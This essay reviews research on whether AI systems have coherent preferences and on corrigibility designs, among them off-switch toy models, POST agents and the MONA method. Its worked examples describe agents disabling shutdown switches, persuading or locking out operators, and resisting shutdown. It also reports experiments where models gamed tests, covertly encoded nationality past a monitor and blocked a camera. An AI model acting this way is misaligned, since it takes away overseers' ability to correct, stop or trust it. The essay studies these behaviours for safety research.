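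Results about money are mixed too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used six tests based on economists' axioms and found broadly stable preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) told models what a person wants, asked them for judgments in dollars on that person's behalf, and tested whether one dollar value per item could explain those judgments. Failing that test is evidence against a utility function that gives each item a single dollar value, but a model could still be consistent over outcomes that the test treats as the same.

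### From answers to actions

A model could rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and used them to predict 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Other models judged the work without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

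Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work done for one it ranked low only 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. The models could have done better, because the work they did when told directly to try hard won 76.8 percent of comparisons. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome could affect their work even though their own rankings didn't. Perhaps the models didn't treat a sentence about a sponsor as a real chance to change the world. In that case, the fitted utilities describe how the models answer questions about outcomes, and we need other evidence that they pursue those outcomes.

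*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made the choices less hypothetical by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences, and their preferences formed cycles less often. But these preferences are about what the model itself does. A model could rank its tasks with perfect consistency and have no preferences about what happens afterward, so this kind of coherence isn't evidence of an outcome-based objective.

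Another approach is to give a model a goal and see whether it uses its abilities to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this with simulated blocks. Shah is one of the authors. Their measure is

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a ruler that gives slightly different readings each time. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm, and the model measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower. If it builds one of 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over the random average, so it scores 0.75. The researchers test each skill separately to estimate what the model could achieve, so a model isn't penalized for being bad at measuring.

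Most of the eight models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks. The models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Encouraging the models helped only somewhat. The domain here is the result the researchers asked for, so a model pursuing some other goal would also score low. Shah's imagined system, which could achieve almost anything but only twitches, would clearly fail.

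Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which would be surprising if the model had just memorized a series of moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. But when there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, which a pure preference for reaching the goal quickly doesn't explain.

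They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were on the grid. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that looking inside a network might one day show which variables its goals are about. Experimenters would then not have to guess the domain from behavior. The map is a small step toward this, because the researchers had told the model which square to reach.

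### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherent" in a different sense. They give a model the same task many times and divide its errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a part that varies, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by error. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

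The researchers tested several models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors varied more on questions where models reasoned for longer. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern. In one model family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence.

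Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model that kept making the same mistake would have scored low. But incoherence can rise without a model becoming more erratic. If bias² falls from 4 to 0.5 while variance falls from 1 to 0.5, incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent even though both kinds of error have shrunk. The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

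This measure has little to do with the expected-utility axioms. The twitching robot does the same thing every time, so all its errors are consistent and its incoherence is 0. An agent that always chose the parrot over the piano, the piano over the bicycle and the bicycle over the parrot would also be perfectly consistent from run to run. The measure also varies by domain. For programming tasks, the researchers compared which tests the code passed, so different programs that passed the same tests counted as the same result. For open-ended safety questions, they compared numerical summaries of the answers' text. A model that solves a problem in a new way each time is consistent by the programming measure but could vary greatly by the text measure.

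## What a design choice for or against coherence amounts to

A designer who wants a coherent AI system, such as a program that runs a warehouse, has at least five separate choices to make.

- What the objective may depend on. The program could care only about how many parcels have left by midnight, or also about what happens during the day, such as whether it blocks a fire exit.
- How simple the objective is. "Ship as many parcels as possible" is a short objective. A list with a separate value for every way the day could go would be too long for any computer to store.
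- How far ahead it looks. The program could count only the parcels it ships in the next minute, or all the parcels it will ship in the next ten years.
- Whether the system searches for high-utility plans. One program might compare thousands of schedules and pick the best, while another always ships the oldest order first. If that rule happens to give the best schedule, both programs do the same thing.
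- Which options it must be able to compare. The program might need a preference between any two schedules, but nobody needs it to have one between shipping parcels and running a hospital.

Only the choice about comparing options bears directly on an axiom, which is completeness. A program that looks a minute ahead can be as coherent as one that looks ten years ahead, and so can a program that gives weight to fire exits. People who expect or want coherent AI often seem to have in mind a simple objective about the distant future, pursued by explicit search. Someone can object to part of that and still accept all four axioms.

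We can judge what a proposal adds by which policies it rules out. Requiring coherence over action-observation histories rules out none, as Shah's construction shows. Requiring coherence over final states rules out some, though often very few. Requiring the program to ship as many parcels as possible by midnight rules out almost everything except efficient shipping, but that restriction comes mostly from the specific goal rather than from coherence.

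### An agent with an off switch

An agent has a task worth 10 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and an operator may stop it first. The agent finishes with probability 0.9 if it disables its off switch, because the operator might still cut the power, and with probability 0.5 if it leaves the switch alone.

When utility depends only on the final state, disabling the switch has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and leaving it alone has 5, so the agent disables the switch.

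A designer could instead choose this utility function over histories:

U(history) = 0 if the agent disabled its switch at any step,
U(history) = the value of the final state otherwise.

The expected utility of disabling the switch is now 0 and that of leaving it alone is still 5, so the agent leaves it alone. Both agents maximize expected utility. But a judge who scores only final states will see the cautious agent give up 4 units.

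This judge could also accuse the cautious agent of inconsistency. Suppose the agent chooses a tool with a 90 percent chance of finishing the task over one with a 50 percent chance, and neither tool affects the switch. Write f for the utility of a finished task and n for that of an unfinished one. The choice of tool requires f > n, but leaving the switch alone requires n > f, so no utility function over final states fits both choices. A utility function over histories can fit both, because it can treat finishing with a working switch and finishing with a disabled one as different outcomes. Philosophers disagree about when it is legitimate to redescribe outcomes this way, but a designer can decide which differences the agent will care about.

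The utility function with the 0 comes from the discussion of Turner's essay *Corrigibility can be VNM-incoherent*. (Roughly, an AI is corrigible if it lets people switch it off or correct it.) In the original version, every final state has a positive value. The difference matters when the agent can't finish its task without disabling the switch. If an unfinished task is worth 0, the agent is indifferent between failing and disabling the switch, but if it's worth 1, the agent prefers to fail.

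Giving these histories a value of 0 is also more reliable than subtracting a fixed penalty. A penalty of 5 would stop our agent from disabling the switch, since 9 − 5 = 4 is less than the 5 it expects from leaving the switch alone. But if the task were worth 20, disabling the switch would be worth 18 − 5 = 13 and leaving it alone only 10.

Participants in the discussion called the function hacky because it rules out the bad policies directly. It also rules out only the behavior written into it, so it gives the agent no reason to seek correction. Manipulating people can still be optimal, for example if the agent could raise its chance of finishing to 0.8 by talking the operator out of pressing the switch.

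| What the agent does | Utility depends only on the final state | 0 for disabling the switch | 0 for disabling it or talking the operator out of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch and the operator alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Talks the operator out of using the switch | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Disables the switch | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With the original rule, the agent turns to persuasion. We could forbid persuasion too, but we might want the agent to tell the operator that the task is nearly done. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. A rule about the switch doesn't cover inappropriate influence, and to write one that does, somebody has to define the term.

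The rule also allows gambles. Suppose a shortcut is certain to finish the task but has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the switch, which the rule counts as disabling it. The shortcut has an expected utility of 9, so the agent takes it. To prevent this, the designer would have to value histories with a broken switch below −40 instead of at 0.

### Paperclips and human control

Steven Byrnes proposes giving an AI a broad concept to follow instead of a list of forbidden actions. His essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) describes an AI that makes paperclips and scores each possible plan on how well it fits two ideas: that there will eventually be lots of paperclips, and that humans will remain in control. The AI then combines the two scores and picks a plan that does well on both.

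The paperclip score depends on how the world ends up, while the control score depends on the whole course of events, because an AI could take control away from people and return it later. Byrnes compares staying in control to "going to the football game", an idea that covers the journey, the game and what people expect to happen afterward. People use such ideas easily, and he expects advanced AI systems to do so too.

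Suppose one plan scores 10 for making paperclips and 2 for keeping people in control, while a second scores 6 and 9. If the AI weights the two scores equally, the plans get 6 and 7.5, and it picks the second. If paperclips count for three quarters of the total, the plans get 8 and 6.75, and it picks the first. Byrnes suggests a weighted average "or something more complicated", so his proposal doesn't yet determine which policies it rules out.

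The formula also affects whether the AI is coherent. If each score is an average over the histories a plan could lead to, then a weighted average of the two scores is an expected utility over histories. The AI is then coherent over histories, although, like the cautious agent with the off switch, it is not coherent over final states.

By contrast, an AI that judged a plan by the lower of its two scores would violate independence. Suppose one plan scores 10 for paperclips and 0 for control, and another scores 0 and 10. The AI would rate both at 0. A coin flip between them would average 5 on each score, so the AI would prefer the flip to either plan. Under independence, a mixture of two equally good options should be exactly as good as each of them.

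Byrnes considers whether the AI might change itself so that it no longer cares about human control. He answers that the AI would judge such a plan before carrying it out and would give it a very low control score. This answer doesn't cover changes the AI makes by accident. He also considers it a hard, open question how the AI would learn the right concept of human control, and what it would do in strange situations where the concept breaks down. It could lower the scores of plans involving such situations or ask a person for help, but it would first have to notice the problem.

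Byrnes originally contrasted preferences over future states with preferences over trajectories, and several readers objected to these terms. One replied that trajectories also happen in the physical world, and that Turner had found an even stronger tendency to keep options open under some preferences over histories than under rewards on states. Byrnes now writes about preferences about future states and "other kinds of preferences".

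The same reader argued that control depends on what would happen if people tried to switch the AI off, which isn't part of what actually happens. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if the operator presses the switch and it stops, or if nobody presses the switch and it keeps running, and 0 otherwise. The operator presses the switch one time in five, and it works 95 percent of the time. The AI's expected utility is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99. If it locks the operator out of the control room, nobody can press the switch, and its expected utility rises to 1. Byrnes wants a concept of control that would rule out locking the door, and he says it would have to involve causes and what would have happened otherwise.

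Byrnes had also suggested that earlier researchers struggled to design corrigible AI because they used utility functions over future states. A commenter pointed out that several of their papers had used utility functions over histories instead. Byrnes thanked them for the correction, but still thought that Yudkowsky and a colleague expected powerful AI to care only about the distant future.

In a later discussion of *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a critic asked Byrnes to invent a simple world and write "the humans remain in control" as a formula in it. The critic noted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried much more concrete versions of corrigibility without success. The critic also worried that if the concept of control is inconsistent, it could be money-pumped in favor of the AI's more consistent goal of making paperclips, which would then determine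 the long-term result.

Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write formulas for such concepts, though human brains use them. He said the essay was meant to rebut the claim that this approach must fail, not to present a plan that would work. He had also become somewhat more skeptical of the approach since describing it in more detail.

The AI safety researcher Max Harms objects to combining the two aims at all. He wants to train AI to defer to human control as its only goal, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. Harms argues that if deference is just a limit on other goals, those goals still give the AI reasons to resist shutdown. In the example with two plans, the AI has such a reason because the plan that takes control from people scores 4 points more for paperclips.

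### Agents that don't care when they stop

Thornley, who argued that no coherence theorem forces an agent to have complete preferences, wants to use incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. The length of a trajectory, or history, is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. A POST-agent can prefer making six paperclips in ten steps to making five in ten steps. But it has no preference between a ten-step history and an eleven-step one, however many paperclips it makes in either.

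Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference between them if it chooses at random. To train POST, he would give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked with some simple reinforcement-learning agents.

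Thornley argues that this does not imply a POST-agent would resist shutdown at random, because real agents choose between lotteries. A competent agent gives every trajectory length at least a tiny probability, whether or not it resists. Lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths count as same-length lotteries, so the agent can have preferences between them.

The proof begins by extending POST from histories to lotteries. Thornley assumes that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. He also assumes that the agent's preferences never form a cycle, and adds a technical condition about lotteries that share some lengths but not all. Together with POST, these conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries.

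The next assumption is that an agent won't give anything up to change the probabilities of outcomes it has no preference between. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavor and you have no preference between the flavors, you won't bribe the seller to make mint more likely. Since a POST-agent has no preference between histories of different lengths, it won't give anything up to make a longer history more likely. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality. More precisely, if one lottery is at least as good as another for every length and better for some length, the agent chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

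In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting it.

| Choice | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

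An agent that maximizes expected paperclips will resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of history. It makes more paperclips at both lengths by allowing shutdown, so it does.

Neutrality doesn't settle the choice when one option is better for a short history and the other for a long one. Suppose an agent works for a user and cares about the user's bank balance. It can take $1 now or invest for a later return. Taking the money earns $1 whether or not the agent stops early. Investing earns nothing if the agent stops early and $3 if it doesn't.

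To deal with such cases, Thornley assumes that the four expected-utility axioms hold among lotteries over histories of any single length. He then puts the utilities for different lengths on a common scale and also assumes transitivity and a weaker version of independence. He proves that an agent meeting these conditions adds up its expected utilities for each possible length, without weighting them by the lengths' probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest total. Investing totals 0 + 3 = 3 and the alternative totals 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

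We can follow the proof with these numbers. Write (0, 3) for investing and (1, 1) for taking the money now.

- Make investing slightly worse, so that it becomes (0, 2.5). By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3).
- Move 1.2 units from the long history to the short one, which gives (1.2, 1.3). The agent is indifferent to this change, because of the common scale and the weaker version of independence.
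- Compare (1.2, 1.3) with taking the money now. It is better for both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to (1, 1).

By transitivity, the agent prefers investing. A designer can make some lengths count for more by adjusting the common scale, but the agent can't change these weights through its actions. It therefore acts like an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. The agent doesn't need to believe it lacks this control, since it can know how to prevent shutdown and still not care.

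Suppose our agent with the off switch fails its task only when someone stops it early, and disabling the switch takes 0.1 units of effort. Disabling it leaves the agent with 9.9 instead of 10 if it runs to the end, and −0.1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. A POST-agent that satisfies Neutrality therefore leaves the switch alone. It also doesn't talk the operator out of using the switch if that takes any effort. So POST can rule out ways of resisting shutdown that the agent's designers didn't think to list.

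Thornley's design doesn't rule out other bad behavior, and it can encourage recklessness. Thornley imagines an agent that can either earn $1 legally or steal $2. People then shut it down with a probability of 1 percent if it acts legally and 99 percent if it steals. If it keeps running, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not people shut the agent down, so it steals. On average, the user gets $3 instead of $100. Thornley accepts this as a drawback but points out that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

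Neutrality also doesn't prevent resistance in some cases. An agent might think that if it resists and survives, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips. Resisting then gives 0 or 10 paperclips, and allowing shutdown gives 1 or 3. With equal weights, the totals are 10 for resisting and 4 for allowing shutdown, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, its chance of surviving rises only from 10 percent to 10.01 percent.

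Thornley describes another problem, which involves a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will run for another step but earn nothing more. If it lands the other way, the agent could earn $3 more, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that would make early shutdown less likely in the second case. The robot makes a larger share of the long histories profitable, which raises their average value from $2.50 to $3.33. The short histories are worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is free. If the agent weights short and long histories equally, it would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. After the toss, however, it wouldn't pay anything to resist shutdown.

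POST-agents therefore depart from coherence in two ways. Their preferences over all lotteries are incomplete. Their preferences over same-length lotteries, which Thornley thinks are the only ones a competent agent will face, are complete but violate independence, as the coin toss shows. All four axioms hold only among histories of a single length. Thornley acknowledges that money pumps exist for agents that violate independence, and that an agent might change its preferences to avoid them. He expects this to be difficult and to use up resources, and thinks an agent trying to use as few as possible would probably do it openly.

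### Rewarding actions that a person approves of

Another way to discourage an AI from disabling its switch is to change what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this with a method they call "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Shah is the senior author. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose actions to maximize different totals:

Ordinary: reward for this action + expected rewards for later actions
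MONA: reward for this action + an overseer's approval of this action.

The overseer, who can be a person or another AI system, approves of actions that seem useful for the future. An AI can therefore still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. The approval has to be a forecast that doesn't depend on what actually happens next.

Suppose our agent gets no immediate reward for disabling its off switch. The overseer gives disabling the switch an approval of −5 and leaving it alone an approval of 0, so the agent leaves it alone, even though disabling it would increase the agent's later reward by 4 on average. But if the overseer mistakes disabling the switch for routine maintenance and gives it an approval of 1, the agent disables it.

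Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence the rewards for its later actions. It does have an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by misleading the overseer. They also compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards, in three simple settings where an AI has an incentive to cheat over more than one step.

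In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems too well for training to help much. The model earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that even bad programs passed, so it earned a high reward while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. The researchers ran the training ten times with each method.

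In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the new text. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but it matched their cash flow only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Models with ordinary training learned to covertly encode nationality in the tone of the text. For example, one model described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but was more critical of the same finances when the researchers changed her nationality to English. Models trained with MONA didn't use nationality and did about as well as possible without it. The researchers ran each method five times. In one experiment, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but the ordinary model still encoded it covertly.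 The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The remaining experiment used a simple program that pushes boxes around a grid. The program gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the program blocks the camera, it can push in both boxes, which increases its total reward if doing so takes fewer than 100 extra steps. With MONA, the program pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers let it optimize over more future steps, it learned to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the program had to optimize over more future steps to do the task well.

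Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results in the loan experiment. They gave each rewritten application to a separate model that wasn't being trained, and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The cheating returned because the model in training learned to influence the other model's decision through the tone of its text. The benefit of MONA therefore depends on keeping actual results out of the approval.

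MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, a model could write a program that detects which test is running and prints the expected answer. MONA also doesn't guarantee that an AI will avoid longer schemes. It removes only the incentive that training would otherwise create, and an AI might have learned to pursue such schemes in some other way. MONA therefore makes some policies less likely to result from training, but doesn't rule any out.

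An agent that maximizes the MONA total is coherent over single steps, because it always chooses the action with the highest score. It looks wasteful if we judge it by total reward over a whole episode, because it gives up later rewards. But its policy, like any deterministic policy, is the best one for some utility function over histories.

### What outcome-based objectives do well

These restrictions can make an AI less useful. Byrnes accepts that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also wants people to stay in control. He thinks the more restrained AI could still invent things and carry out long plans, as people do while caring about more than results.

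AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows what an outcome-based objective can achieve. In one game, its move 37 looked like a mistake to top players, who later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that an AI trained with MONA would find it hard or impossible to learn such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have seen the point of it. In Go, this would be only a drawback, since the rules define winning exactly. When a reward only approximates what people want, a surprising move might be brilliant, or it might be a way to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems much more capable than current ones. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most cheating.

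An objective about results can also guide an AI in situations its designers didn't foresee. If a delivery robot has only learned a list of turns to a hospital, the list is useless when a bridge closes, but a robot whose goal is to get medicine to the hospital can look for another road. The same flexibility is dangerous when people are an obstacle to the goal. If engineers add a second off switch, an agent whose only goal is to finish its task has the same reason to disable it as it had to disable the first, and a rule that names only the first switch doesn't prevent this.

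But an objective can apply in new situations without being about final states. "Never interfere with anyone's attempt to switch you off" is about what happens along the way, and it covers switches that nobody has built yet. It will work only if the AI has learned what counts as interfering, just as the delivery robot has to recognize a hospital.

How much an agent loses by following such a rule depends on how often the rule prevents a better action. Our cautious agent loses 4 units whenever disabling its switch would have helped. If this happens in one task out of 100, and the agent can expect 9 units from each of the others, its average falls from 9 to 8.96.
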